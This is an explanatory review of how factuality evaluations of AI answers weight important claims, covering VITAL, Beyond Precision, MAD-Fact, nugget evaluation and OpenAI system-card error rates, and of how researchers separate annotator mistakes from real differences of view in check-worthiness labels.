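Two evaluators can agree about every fact and about which claim is the main one, but still rank the models differently if one chooses a weight of 1.5 and the other chooses 4. The threshold is 2 because Q makes two mistakes on minor claims and P makes none. If Q had made five, the threshold would be 5.

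Evaluators may also disagree about which claim is the main one. Suppose a second evaluator gives a weight of 4 to a claim that Q got wrong and a weight of 1 to the claim that P missed. P then scores 92.3% and Q 61.5%. This could easily happen with the question about what causes ringworm if one evaluator cares most about the cause and another about the treatment.

Real models can score so closely that their ranking depends on how much main claims count. In JSFactCheckBench, Sonnet 5 was slightly ahead of three other models overall but behind them on main claims. A rough calculation from those results, excluding irrelevant claims, puts Sonnet 5 first of the four if main and sub claims count equally, and last if a main claim counts as much as 1.6 sub claims. However, the models were checking claims rather than writing answers, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

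### Labelling claims as vital

Wanner and colleagues used GPT-4o to label claims vital, okay or less important, and told it to ignore whether they were true, so that a wrong answer to the question would still count as vital. Two of their measures, which they call VITAL metrics, are:

vital precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims in the answer

vital recall = vital reference facts that the answer covers / all vital reference facts

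These measures give vital claims a weight of 1 and all other claims a weight of 0. If only the main claim is vital, model P's precision is 0% and model Q's is 100%. A third measure flags any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim.

To test the measures, Wanner and colleagues collected answers to 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o make two altered versions of each answer. One left out the most important information and the other falsified it. For the question about Geronimo's tribe, the first version omitted the opening sentence, and the second said "Sioux" instead of "Apache".

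| Questions | Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | All claims supported | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| One right answer | Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| One right answer | Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| One right answer | Answers flagged | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Open-ended | All claims supported | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
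| Open-ended | Vital precision | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Open-ended | Vital recall | 40.9% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| Open-ended | Answers flagged | 52.7% | 45.5% | 73.8% |

For questions with one right answer, falsifying the key fact lowers the ordinary score by 6 points and vital precision by 24. Removing the fact barely affects either score, because both check only the claims an answer contains, so the omission shows up only in recall. The flag marks nine in ten falsified answers but also 45% of the unaltered ones, so readers can't reliably use it to identify altered answers.

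The labels help much less with open-ended questions, where falsifying the key fact lowers vital precision by 7 points and the ordinary score by 5. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of 29 claims vital in answers to these questions, compared with 4 of 22 in answers to the others. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace. The labels therefore seem to help most with questions where people would probably agree on which claims matter.

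Wanner and colleagues don't report comparing GPT-4o's importance labels with anyone else's. They used a single model because they saw no reason to expect a different result from another, but their own example gives some reason for doubt. In an answer about who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", GPT-4o labelled the song's release in 1987 "less important". When the answer left out the songwriters' names, GPT-4o labelled the same fact "okay". A claim's label apparently depended on what else was in the answer, so two models could state the same fact and get different credit for it.

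### Rating relevance and salience

*Beyond Precision* uses a language model's 1-to-5 ratings of relevance and salience to weight a list of reference facts taken from sources about the question:

importance = α × (relevance − 1) / 4 + β × (salience − 1) / 4

weighted recall = importance of the facts covered / importance of all reference facts

The evaluator chooses α and β. Suppose the list for the Geronimo question has only two facts. The fact that he was Apache gets 5 for both relevance and salience, and the fact that he resisted the US and Mexican armies gets 2 for relevance and 5 for salience. An answer that mentions only the resistance has a weighted recall of 20% if relevance alone counts, 38% if both count equally, and 50% if salience alone counts.

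The researchers scored six models using relevance alone, salience alone, and both ratings together. When they scored only the most important fact, choosing it by relevance alone often gave lower recall than using both ratings, while salience alone did about as well or slightly better. When they scored the whole list, using both ratings gave higher recall than salience alone, but relevance alone often did as well or slightly better. They conclude that the results support using both. But higher recall only shows that models tend to mention the facts with high weights, not that users care about those facts.

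As with VITAL, the researchers do not report checking the ratings against people's judgments. The two ratings may also overlap more than intended. The researchers define salience as how central a fact is to the topic, but they instruct the language model to rate how important the fact is for answering the question. A model following those instructions might give Geronimo's resistance a low rating on both.

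### Counting how many reference answers mention a fact

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, don't ask anyone to judge importance. Three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus) each write a reference answer, and software splits the answers into facts and merges the duplicates. The weight of a fact depends on how many of the three answers mention it:

weight = number of reference answers that mention the fact + 1

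A fact gets a weight of 4 if it appears in all three answers, 3 if it appears in two, and 2 if it appears in one. Weighted precision is the weight of an answer's supported claims divided by the weight of all its claims. Weighted recall is the weight of the supported claims divided by the weight of the whole reference list. Because that list is longer than a good answer needs, the evaluator can set a parameter, γ, to 0.8, so that covering 80% of the total weight counts as complete. The final score, F1, combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

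If every claim appears in at least one reference answer, these weights let the main claim count at most twice as much as any other, so model Q could tie with model P but not score higher than it.

Ning and colleagues compared their scores with human judgments by having two people with undergraduate degrees rate models' answers to 50 questions. The ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the weighted F1 (p = 0.036). That p-value is consistent with nine data points, presumably one for each model tested. With only nine points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.93. The comparison also tests the final scores rather than the weights, and an unweighted score might have matched the ratings just as well. Ning and colleagues don't report how well the two raters agreed with each other.

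A fact that many models mention may be well known rather than important. A warning about a dangerous drug interaction gets the lowest weight on the list if only one of the three reference answers includes it.

### Would rankings survive a change of assessor?

Researchers who evaluate search and question-answering systems have dealt with disagreement about importance for more than twenty years. Wanner and colleagues trace the vital and okay labels to Ellen Voorhees, who in 2003 introduced the "nugget", a minimal piece of correct information that helps answer a question. In 2006, Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman showed how to combine several assessors' labels into grades, so that a nugget counts for more when more assessors consider it important. If four of five assessors called model Q's main claim vital and only one of the five called each of the other claims vital, the main claim would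 count four times as much as each of the others, and Q would win.

Pooling votes gives every system the same weights, but it doesn't show whether the disagreement mattered. To find out, researchers can score the same systems with each assessor's labels separately and compare the rankings. A common measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

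The published scores for *MAD-Fact* show how tau works, though they compare scoring rules rather than assessors. On Chinese questions, changing γ from 1 to 0.8 moves Llama 3.1 from seventh to fourth of nine models. The other models keep their order, so 33 of the 36 pairs are unchanged and tau is 0.83. On English questions, ranking the models by weighted precision instead of F1 gives a tau of only 0.11. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the highest precision and the lowest F1 because its claims are mostly correct but it omits a lot. An evaluator who considers omissions harmless would rank these models very differently from one who considers them serious, even if the two agreed on the weight of every fact.

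A simple identity shows when different weights will change a ranking. For each claim, let Q's advantage be 1 if only Q is right, −1 if only P is right, and 0 otherwise. Then:

Q's weighted lead = Q's unweighted lead + covariance of weight and advantage / average weight

The covariance is positive if Q tends to do better on the claims with higher weights. In the first example, when the main claim weighs 4, Q trails by 10 points before weighting. The second term adds 25.4 points, which puts Q ahead by 15.4.

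If assessors disagree haphazardly, their differences have little to do with which system is right, and with enough claims the second term changes little from one assessor to another. Systematic disagreement doesn't average out. If one assessor values safety warnings and another values historical background, and one system is good only at the warnings and the other only at the background, adding more questions will make the two assessors' opposite rankings more certain.

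The stable rankings found in nugget evaluations would carry over best to AI evaluations that likewise use many questions, compare clearly different systems, and apply one list of facts to every system. The recall measures in *Beyond Precision* and *MAD-Fact* use such a list. Precision measures usually split each answer into claims separately, so every model has its own claims and importance labels. This gives inconsistent labelling another way to affect the comparison.

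A stable ranking is also little help when the score of a single answer matters, as it does when developers use claim scores as rewards in training. It doesn't show whether a system is accurate enough to use, either. Q beats P by 83% to 75% with a weight of 3, and by 89% to 47% with a weight of 10. Both evaluators prefer Q, but one might accept P while the other would reject it.

### Major and minor errors in OpenAI's reports

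Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one major factual error. A language model with web access found the errors in responses to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use.

The card's section on hallucinations doesn't define "major" or report how often people agreed with the grader. The definition could greatly change the result. Suppose each response makes 20 claims, 5% of claims are wrong, and errors are independent. A grader that counts one error in ten as major would report major errors in about 10% of responses, while a grader that found the same errors but counted one in three as major would report about 29%.

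OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, warns that the models used to detect errors may make errors themselves. It says that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, whereas the system card describes GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The post's test used maximum reasoning effort and a search tool, which may explain some of the difference. The post also refers to errors of any kind, while the card's figure for responses covers only major errors.

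Counting errors of any kind also penalises models for saying more. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. For example, if the share of wrong claims falls from 5% to 4% while the number of claims per response rises from 20 to 25, about 64% of responses contain an error both before and after. A reader would need to know how serious the errors were to tell whether the longer answers were an improvement.

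For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measured whether the new response contained any error and whether it repeated the reported one. The card's section on hallucinations has no separate figure for major errors. The second measure reflects importance to some extent, since users presumably report mistakes that bother them. But they can only report mistakes they notice, so someone who believes a false claim about a medicine won't report it.

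The same card shows that a scoring rule can change how models rank on HealthBench, a health benchmark that grades responses against a list of criteria. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because longer responses have more chances to meet the criteria. On the main version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra ranks third of five models before the adjustment and first after it.

Published error rates can also change while the rankings stay the same. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave its hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that results vary by a few percentage points with the model version and test setup, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Astra had the lower rate throughout,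 but whether it met a customer's limit of 3% would have depended on when the customer read the post. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and left out even the number of test items.

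## How can mistakes be told apart from real differences of view?

A single round of labels can't show whether an annotator who disagreed with the others made a mistake. Researchers need more information, such as a second answer from the same person, the person's reason for the label, or answers from people who followed different instructions. This information can expose many slips and show which disagreements persist, but a persistent disagreement can still come from a mistaken opinion.

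### Five sources of a disputed label

Suppose two annotators read the claim "One in four patients now waits more than six weeks to see a doctor", and only one marks it as worth checking. The other could have answered "no" for any of five reasons.

| Source | Why the annotator answered "no" | What would probably change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | They meant "yes" but clicked the wrong button after two hours of labelling | Seeing the claim again |
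| An ambiguous sentence | They took "a doctor" to mean a specialist, for whom a six-week wait is normal | Knowing which kind of doctor the speaker meant |
| Missing background | They didn't know that the official figure is one in ten | Learning the official figure |
| A different threshold | They found the claim fairly important but mark only the most important ones | An agreed cut-off |
| A different value | They care more about claims that stir up hatred than about claims on public services | Perhaps nothing, though they could follow a rule they disagree with |

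Only the slip is clearly a mistake. Missing background is harder to classify, because the annotator judged sensibly from what they knew but would want to change the label after learning the figure. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, and avoids "disagreement" because that word implies the views can't all be valid.

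Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, classify annotation problems by what a project manager should fix. Annotators may not follow the instructions (error), the instructions may leave the answer open (ambiguity), or the item may contain too little information (impossibility). Answers may also depend on personal values or assumptions (subjectivity), or come from the wrong kind of annotator (identity), as when a language model answers a survey of human preferences. Retraining annotators helps with errors, but even well-trained annotators can't tell which kind of doctor a speaker meant if the item doesn't say. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay many annotators.

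They recommend improving the instructions or the categories to address both ambiguity and subjectivity. That suits a team that wants everyone to apply one standard, but it would remove the differences between annotators that a team studying what people value wants to measure.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) points out a risk of circular reasoning. Researchers may take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, then use the supposed subjectivity to conclude that the disagreement is legitimate. Avoiding this requires evidence other than the disagreement itself.

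### Asking the same person again

The simplest test is to give annotators some of the same claims again after a delay. If someone's answer changes, one of the two answers may have been a slip, or the person may have been undecided. If it stays the same, a slip is unlikely, but the other four explanations remain possible. For example, an annotator who doesn't know the official waiting-time figure will probably give the same label twice.

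Researchers rarely run this test. According to Harvey and colleagues, only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research report it. One researcher they interviewed said of people checking their own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

Studies outside fact-checking have compared how consistent annotators are with themselves and with each other. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators judged some of the images again five months later. Their two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.67 between different annotators. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, raters judging unfamiliar faces for gender were about as consistent with each other (0.79) as with themselves (0.87). For dominance, the figures were 0.37 and 0.62, so raters differed in much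 of what they consistently saw in a face.

Repeat labelling can also give confusing results. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Fixed views plus random mistakes wouldn't normally produce this pattern, so the annotators had probably changed how they understood the task in similar ways.

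The test also has practical drawbacks. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) lists its cost and the carelessness that comes with extra hours of labelling, which makes annotators look less consistent than they are. Annotators who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are.

### A simple variance model

A rating of how much a claim deserves checking can be written as a sum of four parts:

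rating = claim's average + annotator's leniency + annotator's stable view of that claim + momentary error

The claim's average is the rating annotators in general would give it. Leniency is how far one annotator's ratings lie above or below other people's across all claims, so it captures a different threshold. The stable view is whatever else that annotator consistently thinks about that particular claim, whether because of their values, background knowledge or reading of ambiguous words. Momentary error changes each time the annotator rates the claim.

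Suppose the four parts are independent and account for 0.40, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20 of the variance in ratings. Two annotators who rate the same claim share only the claim's average, so the expected correlation between their ratings is 0.40. If one annotator rates the claim twice, only the momentary error changes, so the expected correlation between the two ratings is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.80.

When each annotator rates a claim only once, researchers can estimate the claim's average rating and each annotator's leniency. They can't divide the remaining 0.45 between stable views and momentary error, because both look like one annotator's odd rating of one claim. The second and third columns below show two extreme ways to divide it.

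| | Invented example | No momentary error | No stable views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim's average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Leniency | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Stable view of the claim | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Momentary error | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Correlation between two annotators | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between one annotator's two ratings | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Reliability of a five-person average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

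Only the repeated ratings distinguish the three cases. The last row shows how well the average of five annotators would correlate with the average of another five. Averaging divides everything except the claim's own average by five:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 / 5) ≈ 0.77

Reliability rises from 0.40 for one annotator to 0.77 for the average of five, but these figures would be the same whether the people who disagreed had stable views or were clicking carelessly. We therefore can't tell from a reliable average whether the minority was mistaken.

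Psychologists use such models to separate shared from private taste. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, private taste accounted for 59% to 75% of the stable variation in ratings, depending on the style of singing or speech. Counting each rater's general leniency as taste raised this to between 80% and 90%. The corresponding figures in the invented example are 38% and 50%. Researchers studying claims must also choose whether to count leniency as a real difference of view, since an annotator may mark more claims because they believe fact-checkers should check more, or only because they read "worth checking" loosely. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* adds terms for the session, to allow for people being more generous on some days than others.

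### Asking annotators to judge their reasons

A changed answer doesn't show why it changed, so Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected reasons as well as labels in *VariErr NLI*. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Fact-checkers do something similar when they compare a claim with evidence.

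Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

The second round caught some obvious slips. According to one text, there was little effort to convert people in Asia, despite the presence of Jesuits. One annotator had decided this implied that the Jesuits helped to convert them, but gave a reason about a speaker who "does not understand", which seems to belong to a different text. All four annotators, including the one who had written the claim, then rejected it.

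In a less clear case, a text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and one annotator thought this contradicted the statement that they can cost as much as $5. The annotator later rejected that reason, but two of the others, half of all the judges, accepted it. The label still counts as an error under the study's rule.

| Labels kept | Krippendorff's alpha | Different labels per item |
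|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose own author still accepted the reason | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those whose reason at least two of the other three accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Mistakes had evidently added to the disagreement, but plenty remained after annotators withdrew them. The 0.69 is weaker evidence about mistakes, because requiring approval from a majority of the other annotators removes minority views by design. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors in 37.6% of items. That percentage seems to include every item for which someone withdrew a reason, since only 129 of the 878 different labels lost the support of everyone who had chosen them.

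The method can't fully separate errors from changes of mind. Annotators saw other people's reasons in the second round, so someone who withdrew a label may have found another argument more convincing. Someone with a false belief may also defend it in both rounds.

Annotators' reasons can reveal disagreement that their labels don't show. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), a similar study, found that in about 13% of cases people gave the same label but understood the text differently. Two annotators might likewise agree that the waiting-time claim is worth checking, one because it sounds false and the other because an election is near.

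### Hard items or consistent people?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, developed a statistical framework with much the same parts as the model above, but for categories instead of ratings. It can assume either that each item has one correct label or that each annotator has their own correct label for it, which others may not share. They tried both versions on the VariErr data.

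When errors were defined as departures from the consensus, they depended more on the item than on the annotator (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When they were defined as labels whose reasons the annotator later rejected, they depended far more on the annotator (1.19, against 0.05 for the item). The odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher on ambiguous items, but annotators were less likely to reject their own reasons on those items. Part of this ninefold difference arises because ambiguity was measured from the annotations themselves.

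A third analysis asked what determined whether one annotator, acting as judge, accepted a reason:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of these four |
|---|---|---|
| How strict the judge was | 1.16 | 49% |
| Which item it was | 0.94 | 40% |
| The particular pairing of author and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| Who wrote the reason | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a single shared one. They focus on the pairings, which suggest that some people consistently understand each other better than others do. But they treat this as evidence of genuine variation, not proof, since two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

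Their conclusion seems stronger than the evidence supports. Their formula for individual truth requires the variances for authors and pairings to be much larger than the variance for items, but here they are much smaller. The largest variance is for strictness, which may be only a difference in threshold. The pairings also include annotators judging their own reasons, so some of the 10% may come from annotators favouring what they had written. With only four annotators, the figures for differences between people cannot be precise.

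### Unusual votes and spam filters

Another approach takes less work because it uses votes that researchers already have. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) studied tweets that may contain an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Five annotators voted on each of 1,482 tweets and disagreed on 37% of them. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains why the votes alone don't identify mistakes. A tweet that makes several points can overload an annotator, but it can also support more than one reasonable interpretation.

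Pastor and Oostdijk therefore built a profile of how each annotator tends to vote when the other four are unanimous, split three to one, or split evenly. They used it to measure how unusual each vote was for the person who cast it:

deviation = 1 − probability that this annotator casts this vote, given how the other four voted

When the other four annotators agreed, the most conformist annotator voted against them only 1.4% of the time, and the most independent did so 16.5% of the time. A lone dissent therefore has a deviation of about 0.99 for the first and 0.84 for the second. A team that can recheck only a few labels could start with the most conformist annotator's dissents.

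The researchers warn that an unusual vote may not be a mistake. Someone who usually agrees with the others may dissent on the one subject they know well. Regular dissent is also hard to interpret. The most independent annotator dissented about equally often whether the other four were unanimous or split three to one, which the researchers take as a sign of a stable personal standard. But someone who clicked the wrong button at a steady rate could produce a similar pattern. Repeat labelling would help tell the two apart.

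Removing whole annotators is riskier than rechecking votes. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods for finding spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly, on two datasets where the spammers were already known (19 of 123 annotators in one and 40 of 207 in the other). The methods often removed genuine annotators who disagreed with the majority. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators. When they removed more, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine annotators.

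The filters failed partly because they were designed on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer. If the majority considers 80% of claims not worth checking, someone who always clicks "no" will match the majority 80% of the time, perhaps more often than a careful annotator with unusual priorities. A filter based on raw agreement could then keep the spammer and remove the careful annotator. ClaimBuster's builders ran a similar risk when they selected coders by their agreement with three experts.

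### When the wording is the cause

Ambiguous wording can also explain disagreement. In *AMBIFC*, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers whether Wikipedia passages supported or refuted 10,722 claims based on real search questions, or did neither. Agreement between the workers, measured by alpha, was 0.49. Reviewers found failures to follow the guidelines in only 3.2% of the tasks they examined, so such failures probably explain little of the disagreement, though the reviewers could have missed slips that led to plausible answers.

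The researchers then looked for six kinds of unstated meaning in 384 pairs of claims and passages:

| Kind | Claim | What the passage leaves open | Estimated drop in alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague word | Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK | Whether "can" means in practice or by law | 0.65 |
| Missing condition | You cannot have a skunk as a pet | The rule outside Britain, where it is legal | 0.61 |
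| Probable conclusion | It is rare to have six wisdom teeth | How rare six are, if most adults have four | 0.56 |
| Presupposition | The Queen Anne's Revenge was a real ship | Whether recovering its cannons settles the matter | 0.38 |
| Implication | Red-eared sliders can live in the ocean | Whether wintering in ponds and lakes rules it out | 0.30 |
| Unclear reference | Steve Carell will appear in season 9 of *The Office* | Whether the "series finale" is in season 9 | 0.30 |

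Together with negation, quantifiers and length, these categories explained about 37% of the variation in agreement. That is a lot for features of the text alone, although one of the researchers classified nearly all the pairs. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) found that negation and words such as "most" explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement across 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 labels each. Choi found these features with software that did not use the labels, whereas Glockner and colleagues had a person decide whether the verdict depended on an unstated meaning, which is close to asking whether readers could disagree.

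Annotators noticed some of the ambiguity, and could flag a verdict as uncertain or a neutral passage as relevant to the claim. Among passages with at least five labels, agreement (alpha) was 0.21 if anyone had used either flag and 0.55 if nobody had. But claims with vague words, missing conditions or unclear references had low agreement even when nobody had flagged them, which suggests that annotators often don't realise another reading exists. Asking annotators how confident they are will therefore miss some ambiguous claims.

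### Comparing groups

Random mistakes average out across large groups, so a persistent difference between groups must have another cause. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which people in eight countries differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but agreed that support for mass murder is very harmful.

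Groups may mark claims differently for reasons other than values. If nurses mark the waiting-time claim as worth checking more often than other people do, they may care more about hospitals, but they may also know more about what delays do to patients or have a lower threshold for marking claims in general. Researchers could give everyone the same background information and see whether the gap remains. They could also compare how often each group marks unrelated claims, which would reveal a general difference in threshold. Finding no gap wouldn't rule out different values, because people could disagree within each group in the same proportions.

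### Instructions that impose a standard or invite a view

Röttger and colleagues distinguish *prescriptive* instructions, under which annotators apply one standard whatever they think of it, from *descriptive* instructions, under which they give their own judgment. For example, "Mark every claim that gives a figure about a public service" is prescriptive, and "Would you personally want someone to check this?" is descriptive.

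To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and asked each group which of 200 tweets were hateful.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group's instructions seemed to set a common standard, but its members agreed with each other no more than the people who gave personal views. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about, so the third group had probably fallen back on personal opinion. ClaimBuster's question about what would interest the public may also lead annotators to rely on their own opinions.

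Detailed guidelines can produce agreement without changing anyone's opinion about what is hateful, so the rise from 0.15 to 0.78 does not prove that vague instructions had caused the disagreement. Under the rule about public services, an annotator who cares only about hateful claims would still mark the claim about waiting times. Rewriting instructions in this way shows whether people can apply a rule. To find out how much of the disagreement came from vagueness, researchers would have to clarify the question while still asking for a personal judgment.

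Low agreement under prescriptive instructions is a fault to correct, because either the annotators misapplied the standard or the guidelines left gaps. Under descriptive instructions, low agreement may be what the researchers were looking for. Kappa can then at best show how subjective the question is, and researchers still need repeated labels or annotators' reasons to find mistakes. A majority vote can correct occasional errors in applying a standard, but it discards much of what a survey of opinions is meant to collect. One advantage of prescriptive rules is that readers can see them and object to them.

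Descriptive labels also require far more annotators. Five people can reveal that a claim divides opinion, but not what share of the public holds each view. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

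## Is disagreement about claim importance noise or a difference of values?

Disagreement about claim importance is partly noise and partly a difference of values, but existing data can't show in what proportion. The disagreement persists after researchers remove careless mistakes, so it isn't only noise. But people who share values can label a claim differently because they use different cut-offs for importance or expect the same falsehood to have different effects. Few studies have collected enough information to tell these cases apart.

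### Leaving importance to editors

The best argument for letting editors judge importance, as Konstantinovskiy and colleagues did at Full Fact, is that importance keeps changing, so software trained on last year's labels would learn last year's priorities. Ni and colleagues worry that software trained on check-worthy claims about COVID-19 may not recognise what matters in the next crisis. Leaving the decision to editors also makes someone answerable for it. Readers can challenge an editor's choice more easily than thousands of volunteers' judgments buried in training data.

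Editors disagree too. The nine outlets that checked the 2016 debates made very different choices, so letting editors decide which claims matter removes the disagreement from the dataset without resolving it. It can also leave out some people's concerns. *Diverse, but Divisive* (Neumann, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that Snopes used to write about whatever most readers asked about, a rule that can neglect falsehoods harmful to a minority. Someone who scores thousands of AI answers has no editor to consult, and if they ignore importance, they give every claim the same weight, which is also a judgment about importance.

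### Defining importance by context

Ni and colleagues also left check-worthiness out of their labels, but they think researchers could define it by context, such as whether the speaker is influential and the topic controversial. Their example is the claim "human-induced climate change is an immediate and severe threat". Climate scientists may find this self-evident, while people who distrust climate models or prioritize economic growth may want it checked.

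An annotator who sees a claim without its context has to guess who said it. If one annotator imagines a head of government and another imagines a stranger online, they may disagree about the claim's importance even though they would agree if they knew the speaker. Giving annotators the same information could remove some apparent differences of value.

But context doesn't determine how much each consideration should count. Two annotators may know that a president made a trivial error and an unknown user made a dangerous one, and still disagree about which to check first. They may agree that climate change is controversial but disagree about whether that is a reason to check a claim about it. A rule that favours famous speakers and controversial topics would tend to miss harmful claims that few people have noticed yet.

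Ni and colleagues left the details of such a definition to future work. Majer and Šnajder found that giving language models more context didn't improve their check-worthiness labels. This counts only slightly against the proposal, because the models had to reproduce labels that annotators had assigned using other definitions.

### Keeping every label

Barbara Plank, who introduced the term "human label variation", urged researchers in 2022 to treat such variation as useful information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) goes further and argues that preserving it should be a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it reflects the variety of human values. This implies keeping the variation even when it doesn't make a model more accurate.

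The best argument for this view is that a majority vote can make a divided public look united, and if researchers publish only the result, nobody can recover the individual votes. If they publish every vote, anyone who needs a single label can still compute one. A newsroom must eventually decide which claims to check, and Xu and colleagues note that courts face the same problem. Judges issue one binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions beside it. Fact-checkers could likewise choose a claim and record why a colleague would not have checked it.

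However, label variation doesn't always reflect values. In one of Xu and colleagues' own examples, 100 annotators decided whether "technological advances generally come in waves" implies that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two said yes, 17 said it neither implied nor contradicted this, and one saw a contradiction. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different interpretations of how "electronics" relates to "technological advances". There seems to be little reason to preserve this kind of disagreement for its own sake.

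Xu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't yet reliably separate legitimate variation from mistakes, even when annotators explain their labels. Keeping every label therefore means keeping some errors. That is acceptable in an archive, where later researchers can look for the errors, but a minority label isn't automatically evidence that the annotator holds a minority value.

### The reasons annotators gave

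Nenno (2024), in *Is checkworthiness generalizable?*, calls check-worthiness "a notoriously vague concept" and adds that different groups contest its meaning. A clearer definition could remove the vagueness, but people who want different things from fact-checking would still disagree about which definition to adopt. Annotators' reasons should help show whether disagreement in a dataset comes from a vague definition or from different goals for fact-checking.

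Kartal and Kutlu asked their annotators to explain in their own words why a Turkish tweet was check-worthy. The annotators wrote 71 different explanations, which the researchers sorted into 26 groups. The published counts add up to 1,752 reasons, and about two thirds of these concern economics (508), politics (376) or society (287).

Many of the reasons name only a topic, such as "economy" or "health", which doesn't explain why the topic matters. Others predict an effect, for example that a claim "might affect people's political stance" or lead someone to make an important life decision. A few appeal more directly to values, such as human rights or "national values".

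People can also agree on a label for different reasons. All three annotators thought it was worth checking a claim that patients' payments for medical examinations and drugs would rise by 60% and 70%. One cited health, one politics and one social issues. They might well disagree about a similar claim that affected only one of these areas.

The annotators' circumstances may also have affected their labels. They were between 22 and 35, and Kartal and Kutlu suggest this is why they all wanted to check a claim about youth unemployment. If so, a group of pensioners might have labelled the claim differently without either group making a mistake.

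Annotators gave reasons only when they answered "check-worthy", which is the main weakness of these data. They split on 1,254 of the 2,287 tweets, and each time only one side gave reasons. A "no" could have meant that the claim was harmless, obviously false or about people the annotator had never heard of. Kartal and Kutlu themselves recommend collecting reasons for both answers.

### Disagreements that survived discussion

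Daffara and colleagues come closest to showing what remains after annotators correct their mistakes, because their two annotators fixed only slips of attention. These are the final ratings of whether the Italian tweets that each found verifiable were worth checking:

| Rating | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely no | 43 | 145 |
| Probably no | 342 | 380 |
| Neither yes nor no | 17 | 123 |
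| Probably yes | 807 | 574 |
| Definitely yes | 204 | 210 |

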